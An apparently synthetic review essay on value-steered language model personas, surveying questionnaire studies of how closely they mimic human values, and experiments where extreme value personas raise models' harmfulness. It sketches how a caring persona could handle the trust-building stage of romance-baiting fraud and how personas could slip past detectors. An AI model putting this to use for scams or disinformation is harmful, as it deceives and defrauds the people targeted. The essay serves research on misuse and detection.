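# Misuse of value-steered language model personas for social engineering and disinformation, and how such personas might be detected

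## Values, personas and the dual-use warning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Most people encounter one as a chatbot with a steady character, usually a polite and helpful assistant. That character is a persona, which is the set of traits, views and manner of speaking that a model presents. The same model can present many other personas. If a user asks for a retired sea captain or a worried parent, the next replies will sound like one.

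A persona can also have values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven models short descriptions of a person who prizes one thing above others, such as security or the welfare of friends. They found that the models then answered psychological questionnaires in patterns close to those of people. In their ethics statement, they warned that someone could use the same method to create characters for fraud or propaganda, and asked for ways to detect them. Judging that warning requires some knowledge of how a prompt produces a character and what psychologists mean by a value.

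### How a prompt makes a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a prompt gives a language model a persona. Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the words or word fragments so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. The program draws one fragment from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. A prompt is an early part of that text. Before a chat begins, developers usually insert a prompt, hidden from the user, that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers. Because the model learned from a vast amount of human writing, the most likely continuation is roughly what someone who fits the description would write. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and deleting the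 description also removes the character.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the model's training, adjusting its parameters so that its replies come closer to what the developer wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the helpful assistant as a character that developers refine in this way, out of a repertoire the model acquired from its first training on text. The change lasts and affects every later user. Fine-tuning also requires training examples, computing power and access to the parameters or to a training service. A prompt takes a few typed sentences, so a warning about prompts applies to many more potential misusers than a warning about fine-tuning would.

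A few sentences of description leave most of a persona unspecified, and the model fills in the rest as it goes. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model is asked to think of an object, answer questions about it, and then reveal it. If the last reply is regenerated, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. They argue that a model similarly holds a range of possible characters and narrows it during the conversation. This would explain how a line about one value could bring a whole set of attitudes with it, since the characters who fit that line in the model's training text tended to have those attitudes.

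The character does not start from nothing, though. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, took forty stories, froze each one partway through its plot, and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they compared the choice with what the same model did once they had removed the persona. They describe the two influences as a product, which in simplified notation is:

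$$P(a) \propto C(a) \times W(a)$$

How likely a character is to take an action at a given point in the story depends on how strongly the persona calls for that action and how readily the model produces it whichever character it is playing. In interviews inside the stories, the characters stayed recognisably themselves throughout. Yet on three choices in four the model's default was already consistent with the persona, and the persona demonstrably changed how hard a character pushed on fewer than one choice in five. When the two differed, the model's default was more cautious. But when a persona called for misconduct such as threats, theft or deception, five of the six models still followed it about four times in five. A prompt for a ruthless character therefore meets some resistance that a prompt for a kind one does not, but it would be unwise to rely on that resistance.

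### Ten values in a circle

The value descriptions are based on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide a person's life. Their generality distinguishes values, such as security, from attitudes, which concern particular things, such as a tax or a neighbour. The theory holds that people everywhere recognise much the same values but rank them differently. Schwartz derives ten values from three needs that every human group has to meet: biological needs, social coordination, and the group's survival.

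| Value | What a person who holds it wants | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently, to create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared: openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise as competence | Self-enhancement |
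| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To restrain impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | To respect and keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
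| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The table lists the values in roughly their order around Schwartz's circle, so the last row is also next to the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so a person can usually pursue both at once. Values on opposite sides conflict. In Schwartz's example, seeking success for oneself tends to obstruct helping others who need it. Two oppositions organise the circle: self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and openness to change against conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The conflict applies to single acts, and people do pursue competing values through different acts at different times (Schwartz, 2022).

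The circle also predicts how attitudes relate to values. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value and least with another, its correlations with the remaining values should fall steadily in both directions round the circle. For example, if voting for the left goes most with universalism and least with security, its correlations with benevolence, tradition and conformity, which lie between them on one side, should grow progressively weaker and then turn negative. A researcher who knows one strong value can therefore form expectations about the other nine and about many opinions.

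That makes a persona's coherence measurable. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) use a later version of the circle with 19 narrower values. They point out that a person who scores high on dominance is unlikely to score high on benevolence. If a model's answers within one conversation show both, they could not plausibly have come from a single person. Rozen and colleagues tried several ways of getting a more human pattern, including adding an instruction to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, which they call a Value Anchor.

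Yehudai and colleagues wrote one such value prompt for each of the ten values, using descriptions that Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv published in 1995. The prompt for benevolence has two sentences. The first is "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values benevolence." The second describes benevolence as care for the welfare of people one sees often, and as "being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal, and responsible". The researchers put this prompt before each question. It doesn't mention charities or politics, though the questions ask about both.

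Yehudai and colleagues do not claim that the answers come from anything like a human psychology, and they concede that the wording of the prompts may affect the results considerably. Their design is also odd in that each prompt creates a persona with one dominant value, although survey work they cite found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value.

### The warning and its five claims

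Yehudai and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that the mechanism which aligns a model with prosocial values "can theoretically be inverted" to produce coherent antisocial or manipulative behaviour. They write that malicious actors could "engineer convincing personas for social engineering or disinformation campaigns". Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access, and disinformation is falsehood spread on purpose. This is a dual-use concern, because the same tool can serve good and harmful ends. The word "theoretically" is fair because their experiments compared models' questionnaire answers with existing human data and did not test whether people who met a persona would trust it.

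Related papers give similar warnings. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which used prompts to raise and lower traits such as agreeableness, warns that a personality chosen to suit the user could be used for harmful persuasion. *HumanLLM* (2026), which trains models to imitate human psychological patterns such as deference to authority and reciprocity, makes the stronger claim that a faithful imitator has a "heightened capacity for social engineering". This agreement is weak evidence, because researchers write ethics sections to list what could go wrong, and several groups can arrive at the same reasoning without having measured anything.

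The warning bundles together at least five claims, which could come apart:

1. Value prompts give a model a coherent persona.
2. The method works for antisocial values as well as for kindly ones.
3. Coherence makes a persona more convincing to the people who meet it.
4. Convincing personas cause harm.
5. It is possible to detect such personas.

Questionnaires help researchers assess coherence, because they can compare a model's pattern of answers with the human one, but they are weaker evidence of how the model will behave. Gregory Serapio-García, a co-first author of the study on personality traits, said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a form and then act aggressively in a real task under the same prompts. The study also had models write social media updates and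 checked that the intended personality showed in them, but writing an update is very different from talking with a stranger for weeks.

The relevant evidence on antisocial values comes from experiments that give models harmful or extreme characters. It is unclear what inverting the method would mean here, because Schwartz's circle contains no antisocial value. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence, but many decent people hold them, and power was already among the ten published prompts. Wanting status differs from wanting to cheat people, and manipulation is a way of treating others that could serve almost any value in the table. Convincing answers from a model playing a power-seeker are therefore weak evidence that it can play a manipulator.

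Trials with people are needed to test whether a coherent persona is more persuasive. Targets see only the persona's messages, not its questionnaire scores, and might respond far more to warmth, quick replies or flattery than to consistent priorities. The cleanest test would vary the persona's coherence and hold everything else fixed. Trials can also provide evidence of harm if they measure whether participants hand over information, comply with requests or change their minds. Reports of real scams and propaganda campaigns document actual victims and losses, which laboratory trials cannot, but it is hard to tell from them how much the persona contributed. If coherence added nothing to persuasion, synthetic characters might still do a great deal of damage, but value prompts would contribute little to it.

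The detection claim differs somewhat from the others because it is a request. Yehudai and colleagues ask for detection methods without arguing that good ones can exist. Relevant evidence includes tests of detectors on texts and accounts, measurements of how consistent personas are over time and of a model's internal activations as it writes, and mathematical results on how accurate any detector could be.

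### What the persona shows and what the operator wants

A synthetic persona is an apparent person whose words a language model writes. Its operator is the person or group that sets it up and directs it. Its displayed values are the values it shows its audience. These may have nothing to do with the operator's purpose, but the ethics statement's discussion of inversion tends to blur the two.

The benevolence prompt describes rather well a friend someone might meet online, who writes most days, remembers that a sister is ill, and never seems impatient. An operator could use this persona for some weeks before steering the target into a fake investment. Every message up to that point may display benevolence, even though the operator's purpose is theft. If the persona were openly cold and greedy, the target would probably stop replying in the first week.

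Real frauds already use messages that mirror a victim's interests and values. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build an intimate friendship or romance by text before drawing the victim into fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. Much of the work consists of sending these personal messages every day for weeks or months. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust. Once a victim trusted them, they had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. A model could therefore take over the trust-building without ever mentioning a payment. Gressel and colleagues argue that existing safeguards fail because empathetic, supportive conversation is "benign in isolation".

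The bad purpose also comes from the operator, not the model, and the operator does not need to type it in. Shanahan and colleagues insist that no entity with an agenda of its own sits behind the characters a base model plays. Marks and colleagues are less sure that this holds for every assistant built on such a model, and leave the question open. The question hardly arises for the caring friend, because the fraud can work without any hidden motive in the software.

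Some operators do want personas that display antisocial values. An influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion or public debate) may call for a character full of contempt for one side, and an extortionist could use a frightening one. Experiments with antisocial values are directly relevant to those cases, but much less so to ordinary fraudsters, who could get by with a model that refused every request to play a villain.

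The distinction also makes it harder to define what a detector should look for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the problem that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent of its own, so a detector that searches the model's internal workings for such intent may find none. With the caring friend, even the character can be sincere, except in pretending to be human. A detector might look for that pretence, or for signs that a prompt induced the character's values, but it could find either without revealing the operator's plan. For example, a lonely person's companion app and a scammer's account could use exactly the same benevolence prompt.

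## Questionnaire experiments: how closely value prompts reproduce human patterns

Most of the evidence that a value prompt gives a model a coherent persona comes from two experiments that share an author, Naama Rozen of Tel Aviv University. In both, models filled in questionnaires hundreds of times under different prompts, and the researchers compared the pattern of answers across those runs with the pattern across people.

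### Three hundred respondents from one model

Rozen and colleagues used a questionnaire of 57 short portraits, such as a person who finds it important never to annoy anyone. The respondent rates each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and three portraits measure each of 19 values. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). Each model answered the full questionnaire 300 times per prompt, each time in a single conversation. They ran everything at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model picks the most likely word.

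The researchers compared five prompts. The basic one contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three others told the model to answer as a particular person, identified by a title and surname, by demographic facts (age, gender, occupation and hobby), or by a short character sketch that the model had written itself. The fifth, the Value Anchor, gave the model a single priority, such as obeying rules or caring for the people close to it. Its wording came from a different values questionnaire, so the prompt did not simply give the model the answers.

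The human ranking of values was fairly easy to reproduce. People in most countries put caring for those close to them near the top and power over others at the bottom, and many combinations of model and prompt came close to this order, with rank correlations above 0.8.

Correlations between values are a harder test. People who rate power highly tend to rate achievement highly too, and benevolence low. Rozen and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 runs. They then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a flat map where strongly correlated values lie close together. For people, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to match, as closely as possible, a map from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, then added up the remaining squared distances, so a score of zero would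 be a perfect fit.

| Prompt | Remaining mismatch, lowest to highest across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic facts | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Character sketch | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The Value Anchor did best in nearly every comparison, though demographic facts narrowly beat it for the larger Gemma model at the higher temperature.

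With only the basic instructions, a model either gave almost the same answers every time or contradicted itself, for example by rating two portraits of the same value very differently. Neither pattern resembles the answers of a population. Three hundred near-identical questionnaires amount to one respondent, and correlations require differences between respondents. Raising the temperature adds differences, but they are random and separate for each item, so they don't make power and achievement scores rise together. Names do vary the respondent, but a model can infer little about someone's values from a surname.

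The anchored personas differed from one another much as people do, but as a group they rated tolerance higher and power over others lower than people do. GPT-4's anchored personas rated power over others 2.14 points below their own average rating, compared with 1.40 points below for people. Gemini Pro's rated tolerance 1.93 points above their average, compared with 0.37 points above for people.

### How single-value personas make a circle

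A Value Anchor prompt names one value and doesn't specify how the model should score the other 18. Rozen and colleagues examined the pattern of scores by centring each curve on the anchored value and then averaging the curves. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and values on the opposite side scored lowest. A sine wave fitted the averaged curve well for every model except the smaller Gemma.

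The invented answers below, from three personas each anchored on one value, show why that is enough to produce human-like correlations.

| Persona anchored on | Power | Achievement | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The three personas score 6, 5 and 2 on power and 5, 6 and 3 on achievement. Both values are high for the first two personas and low for the third, and their correlation is 0.84. The benevolence scores are 2, 3 and 6, each exactly 8 minus the power score, so power and benevolence correlate at −1. On a map, power and achievement would be close together and benevolence would be far from both.

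The same thing happens all the way round the circle. In an idealised version, each value $i$ has a position on the circle at angle $\theta_i$, and a persona anchored at angle $a$ gives it the score

$$x_i(a) = m + A\cos(\theta_i - a)$$

where $m$ is the average score and $A$ is how strongly the persona leans towards its anchor. With anchors at even intervals round the circle, the correlation between any two values $i$ and $j$ across the personas works out as

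$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

With ten values spaced 36 degrees apart, neighbours correlate at 0.81, values two steps apart at 0.31, and opposites at −1, so multidimensional scaling arranges the values in a circle. The main accomplishment is the smooth fall-off within each persona, since nothing in the prompt tells the model that someone devoted to obeying rules should care less for novelty. The human-like map follows automatically from that fall-off if the personas cover the whole circle.

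The strength $A$ does not appear in the second formula. If all the scores in the table were shrunk in the same way to within a fraction of a point of each other, with power at 4.6, 4.5, 4.2, the correlations would be identical. A population of fanatics and a population of people with mild leanings can therefore produce the same circle, although anyone talking to them would quickly notice the difference.

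### Seven models and over five million questions

Yehudai and colleagues extended this approach from values to behaviour. They put more than five million questions in total to seven models: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507.

The first experiments used yes-or-no statements to test for traits and views in areas such as politics, religion, ethics and personality. Each trait or view, such as an interest in sports, had 50 statements. Personas with opposing values gave opposing patterns of agreement. Those anchored on conservation and self-enhancement agreed more with politically conservative statements, as people with those values tend to. When the prompt named a value without the sentence describing it, the expected pattern appeared only in part, so the description evidently accounts for much of the effect.

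For the comparison with people they used the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, a relative of the one in the earlier experiment that measures the ten basic values. They ran each question 100 times per prompt and pooled the answers into a simulated population. As before, they turned the correlations between values into a map and laid it over the human one. The values similarity score is

$$S_V = 1 - d$$

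where $d$ is the mismatch that remains after shifting, turning and resizing the model's map, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yehudai and colleagues multiply the score by 100 in their tables and describe it as a correlation, although it is really a measure of how well two maps fit. Some fit would arise by chance, because turning and resizing can improve the match between any two scatters of ten points.

Giving each of the ten personas an equal share of the population produced an average score of 79.4. The best mix weighted the personas by survey estimates of how many people have each value as their dominant one, and used the unprompted model to represent the many people who have none. It averaged 82.8 and was the best mix for six of the seven models. The gain is small, but it makes sense because a population in which everyone has a dominant value is not much like a human one. Another mix, which gave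 more weight to the value prompts whose own runs best matched the human correlations, scored 78.8, slightly worse than equal shares.

The second score concerns the links between values and behaviour. For each value and each behaviour, the researchers computed a correlation across the simulated population, such as how closely universalism goes with donating to environmental groups. This gives a grid, $C^{(M)}$ for the model, with ten rows and a column for each behaviour. Human studies supply a matching grid, $C^{(H)}$. The behaviour similarity score flattens each grid into a list and correlates the two lists:

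$$S_B = \rho\left(\mathrm{vec}(C^{(H)}),\ \mathrm{vec}(C^{(M)})\right)$$

A score of 100 would mean that the same links are relatively strong, and the same links relatively weak, in the model as in people. The results varied considerably.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | People in the human studies | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Keeping 15 shekels, or giving it up to benefit a partner and a social cause | 46 Israeli business students | 77.7 | 59.4 and 87.9 |
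| Everyday behaviour | How often the respondent does 85 ordinary things | Adults and students in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States | 72.5 | 60.1 and 78.5 |
| Big Five | Personality traits such as extraversion | 246 Israeli psychology students | 64.4 | 54.9 and 70.6 |
| Donation causes | Likelihood of giving to nine kinds of charity | 276 Australian and 1,042 American donors | 45.2 | 36.9 and 49.8 |
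| Prosocialness | Helping, sharing, caring and empathy | 340 and 245 young Italian adults | 39.1 | −4.1 and 60.4 |

The charity game has the best average score but by far the smallest human sample. With 46 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.54, so the human correlations that the models matched so well are themselves rather imprecise. Yehudai and colleagues mark almost all the behaviour scores as statistically significant, but their test only checks whether the average over 100 resamplings of the model's answers differs from zero. It does not account for uncertainty in the human data, and a very weak resemblance could pass it.

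Prosocialness matters most for a persona like the caring friend, and it has the weakest average. It yields only one behaviour, so each grid has just ten entries and a few misplaced ones can lower the score sharply. The smaller Llama scored −4.1, which means its pattern bore no relation to the human one. Models may score low because they describe themselves as helpful whatever value they are prompted with, which would leave little variation for values to explain. If so, a low score would not hinder a fraudster, who needs the persona to sound helpful but does not need a power-loving version of it to sound less helpful.

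The mix that best reproduced the human value map did slightly worse on behaviour than equal shares did, for all seven models. No single mix seems to produce a realistic population.

The researchers also replaced the value prompt with a completed values questionnaire, from which the model had to infer the respondent's values. The average behaviour score fell from 59.0 to 41.5. GPT-OSS-120B scored about as well as it did with the explicit prompt (67.6 against 65.6), while Qwen3 fell from 56.4 to 16.8. Some models can evidently infer a person's values from examples, so a detector that looked for explicit value statements in the prompt would miss personas created this way.

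### From a population to a person

Both of Yehudai and colleagues' scores describe groups of personas, whereas someone who receives messages from a synthetic persona encounters only one. Neither score drops when the model exaggerates human patterns, because correlations don't reflect how much the personas differ. The behaviour score also doesn't reflect how strong the correlations are overall. If the human correlations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the model's were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the score would still be a perfect 100.

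Models do exaggerate, at least when given demographic personas. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The models' answers to the 40-item values questionnaire mostly shifted in the right direction, but about three times as far as the human differences. Such a persona resembles a caricature, which might put off some targets but might go unnoticed in a partisan argument online.

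Simulating a particular individual is harder still. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of Americans who had answered the World Values Survey, a large international poll. Each description contained up to eight facts, such as age, religion, income and occupation. The model then answered 31 of the survey's questions as that person. Llama-2-13B chose the person's actual answer 36.6% of the time with the description and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B did so 39.8% of the time with the description and 39.1% without it. Random guessing would score 27.3%. The persona made no significant difference overall, and its largest effects were on small groups, where it sometimes made the answers worse.

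Both of those models are small, and demographic facts only weakly predict a person's opinions, so a description of the person's values might have worked better. An ordinary fraudster doesn't need this kind of accuracy, because the caring friend only has to seem plausible to the target. Accuracy would matter more to someone impersonating a specific relative or colleague, for whom these results are discouraging. The results are also a warning against using such personas in place of human respondents in opinion research.

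For the misuse question, the most useful evidence from the two experiments is therefore the curve within each anchored persona. It shows that a model can play a character who cares about one thing and, in the same conversation, plays down what conflicts with it. A reader could notice that kind of coherence. However, the experiments measured it only with questionnaires, which have two weaknesses as a guide to how a persona would behave in conversation.

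### Models that know the questionnaire

Schwartz's questionnaires have been in print for decades and are very likely in the models' training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how familiar 21 models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were with four psychological questionnaires, one of which was the 40-item questionnaire that Yehudai and colleagues used. When the researchers blanked out the key word in a values item, the models restored it 57% of the time on average. The models made almost no errors in identifying which value an item measured. Asked to pick the answer that would produce a given score, they missed by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 for random choice.

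This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. When Han and colleagues gave the models an item's number and asked for its full text, their attempts were on average no closer to the original than a dictionary-style definition of the value would be. A reader who had never seen the questionnaire could also guess that an item about being in charge measures power. The target-score test told the models which value was being measured and what score to aim for, so it shows that they can adjust their answers to reach a target, but not that they do so unasked.

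A more important problem is that models can easily tell what the questionnaire items measure. Song and colleagues asked models whether each item measured a given value. The models were highly accurate on the standard questionnaires but near chance on realistic replies to everyday requests. The researchers then hid the obvious cues by rewriting the questionnaire items to describe concrete behavior instead of the trait or value. Answers about the same personality trait became much less consistent in all eight models. For values, the drop was smaller and appeared in only five of the eight, so obvious wording explains at most part of the consistency in answers about values.

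A value prompt makes this worse, because it contains the textbook definition of the value that some of the items measure. A model told that it values "social status and prestige" will have little trouble rating a portrait of someone who wants status. The behaviour questionnaires only partly avoid this problem. The universalism prompt mentions protecting the environment and the tradition prompt mentions religion, and the donation questionnaire asks about environmental and religious organisations. Donations still scored only 45.2, which counts somewhat in the experiment's favour, because one would expect a higher score if the models were merely matching words.

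### Answers and actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether language models show what psychologists call a value-action gap, a difference between what people say they care about and what they do. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics to make scenarios such as religion in the United States. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, 14,784 actions in total. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B, stated whether they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. One model, for example, disagreed with the value of social power at work in India but chose to make the team's decisions and enforce its deadlines.

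The models' stated values carried some information about the actions they chose, but were wrong too often to be a good basis for predicting any single action. The researchers call the misalignment substantial. Their main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, and the models' overall results ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores are low partly because F1 was calculated for "disagree" answers, which made up only 20 to 30% of the total. Answers on the two tasks conflicted in 14 to 19% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from two unrelated sets of answers that were each three-quarters "agree".

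Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write advice, which is closer to what a target would see than a choice between two options on a screen. Their 4,941 scenarios describe personal dilemmas without naming any value. A model first marked which of the ten values its advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice, and a second model judged which values the text promoted. On a subset of 500 scenarios, agreement between the marked and judged values scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for the four models tested, compared with about 0.30 for random labels.

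Making the models reason step by step before writing lowered the match for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and raised it slightly for Gemini-3-Flash. In GPT-4o, power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, whereas security and universalism usually carried over. The judging model agreed only moderately well with human annotators, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If a model playing a power-hungry character also leaves power out of what it writes, the character will seem milder than its questionnaire answers suggest.

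None of these models was playing a persona, so the two studies offer only limited evidence about value prompts. A gap in the default assistant may shrink or grow when a prompt emphasises one value. Two other experiments did use personas. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers told models to be especially agreeable or self-controlled. Whether a model had received such a prompt could be detected reliably from its self-descriptions, but mostly not from its behaviour in tasks.

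Song and colleagues ran the more detailed test, using realistic conversations. They took 104 requests that people had sent to chatbots or advice forums, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in values questionnaires. Together, the ratings and questionnaire answers linked the replies to particular values. Because a language model assigns a probability to any text, the researchers could calculate how likely each model was to produce each reply, and so which values its writing favoured.

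The two methods gave quite different results. Rankings of the ten values from two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire correlated at 0.74 on average, while rankings from the 40-item questionnaire and from the probabilities of replies correlated at 0.31. The value that a questionnaire item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. Among the realistic replies, it explained between 2 and 7%, compared with 4% expected by chance. The replies themselves do not seem to be at fault, because people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with.

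When Song and colleagues added the demographic personas, the gap widened. On the 40-item questionnaire, 62 of 80 shifts in values went in the same direction as the differences between real groups. In the probabilities of replies, 40 of 80 did, which is the number expected by chance. These results are for GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, which belong to the model families in which Yehudai and colleagues found some of their best behaviour scores. All five of their behaviour measures are also questions, including the charity game, which involves no real money.

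Song and colleagues' result does not refute the claim about value prompts. With a demographic persona, the model has to work out what an elderly person, for example, probably values and then write accordingly. A value prompt removes the first step. Ready-made replies may also miss what a model would write freely. A next experiment could test the ten value prompts on the same everyday requests and let the models write their own replies. It would also have to go beyond the first reply, because Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Model vs. User* that value steering that works early in a conversation often fades or reverses after a few turns.

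### Newer models

The seven models in Yehudai and colleagues' experiment, the newest of which date from 2025, are all well behind the best models of late 2026. The results are mixed on whether stronger models would do better. Mixtral and the larger Llama 3, both from an older generation, produced better value maps than either GPT-OSS model, but Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B did best on behaviour. Extrapolating from seven models is risky, but stronger models seem more likely to improve on the links between values and behaviour than on the circle of values, which even Flan-T5-XXL, a model from 2022, reproduced fairly well.

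Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, surveyed 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They measured the default values that a value prompt would have to change, but did not test such prompts. Most of the prominent models clustered tightly, at some distance from the average of any country. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most when the researchers added situations involving economic pressure, social norms, risk or hierarchy, while benevolence and universalism hardly moved. Under heavy pressure, stimulation and hedonism mostly shifted downward, so the study does not show that a prompt can easily make a new model value them more. In two small models, the researchers also classed power as a value that needs fine-tuning to change properly. The stability of benevolence is useful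 to an operator who wants a persona to display it, since the models already answer in much that way by default.

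## Experiments that give models antisocial or extreme values

Yehudai and colleagues did not try to invert their method, and none of the ten values they used represents malice. Researchers who wanted a harmful character have instead pushed an ordinary value to an extreme, trained models towards traits such as deception, or asked them to play villains from novels.

In one experiment, value-based personas made five models' answers far more harmful. In another, leading models played villains noticeably worse than they played heroes. The difference in what the models had to produce explains most of this apparent conflict, because voicing an extreme opinion takes much less skill than deceiving someone.

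### Extreme opinions

Safety tests mostly use malicious requests. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious problem, in which the request is innocent and the persona holds a legitimate view. Its example is a person with traditional religious convictions who argues against same-sex marriage. A model that plays this part with enthusiasm may demean gay people.

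The researchers collected about 11,000 controversial statements from a debate website and news reports, and paired each with two opposed personas based on Schwartz's values. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, meaning how far they violated principles taken from UNESCO's work on global citizenship, such as human rights and respect for diversity. A second rating, faithfulness, measured how well an answer expressed the persona's values. The table gives average scores for five open models before and after further training to reduce harm.

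| Model | Harmfulness without persona | Harmfulness with persona | Harmfulness after training | Faithfulness with persona | Faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

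The rise is steep in every model, but it is a worst case, and a typical value prompt would have a much smaller effect. Plain value descriptions were usually too mild to produce harm, so Shen and colleagues searched for more extreme characters and kept those that produced it. They succeeded for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics. The character in their published example is a zealot, far more extreme than someone who merely cares about security. Still, the personas they found using GPT-4o-mini also worked on five models from other companies, so the weakness is not limited to one developer's models.

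GPT-4o-mini's ratings are reasonably reliable. Three people labelled 60 of the answers and agreed with 93% of its "harmful" labels. They also judged as harmful 24% of the persona answers that it had rated safe, so its ratings may be somewhat lenient.

Personas built on power and tradition produced harm most reliably, while those built on universalism, stimulation and self-direction produced less. The principles used to judge harm probably explain part of this difference, since they include respect for diversity, which is close to Schwartz's definition of universalism. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the principles too close to liberal democracy, but argue that no other set has such broad international support.

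To reduce the harm, the researchers had a language model rewrite the harmful answers to respect the principles while still expressing the persona's values. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten answers. Harmfulness fell by 0.15 to 0.37, and faithfulness stayed above 0.63. Another form of training, using pairs of better and worse answers, made the Llama and Qwen models safer still but less faithful. In Llama, for example, harmfulness fell from 0.25 to 0.18 and faithfulness from 0.67 to 0.56. The researchers also trained versions that let a user set safety and faithfulness separately, and these often gave a better combination of the two.

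A company could use this training to make its own chatbot safer without forbidding strong opinions. The training would do little against an operator who runs an open model, because versions without the extra training remain available.

### Help with harmful requests

*Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's values affect how readily it assists with wrongdoing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately on 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with one value or one higher-order group of values rated 6 and everything else rated 1, and the other 140 copied real respondents to the European Social Survey. The training text was about 8,000 arguments on social issues, almost none of them toxic. For comparison, the researchers gave the untuned model a prompt that defined the ten values and listed a person's score on each. Fine-tuning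 reproduced the intended profile more closely than the prompt did, with an average error of 0.076 compared with 0.108.

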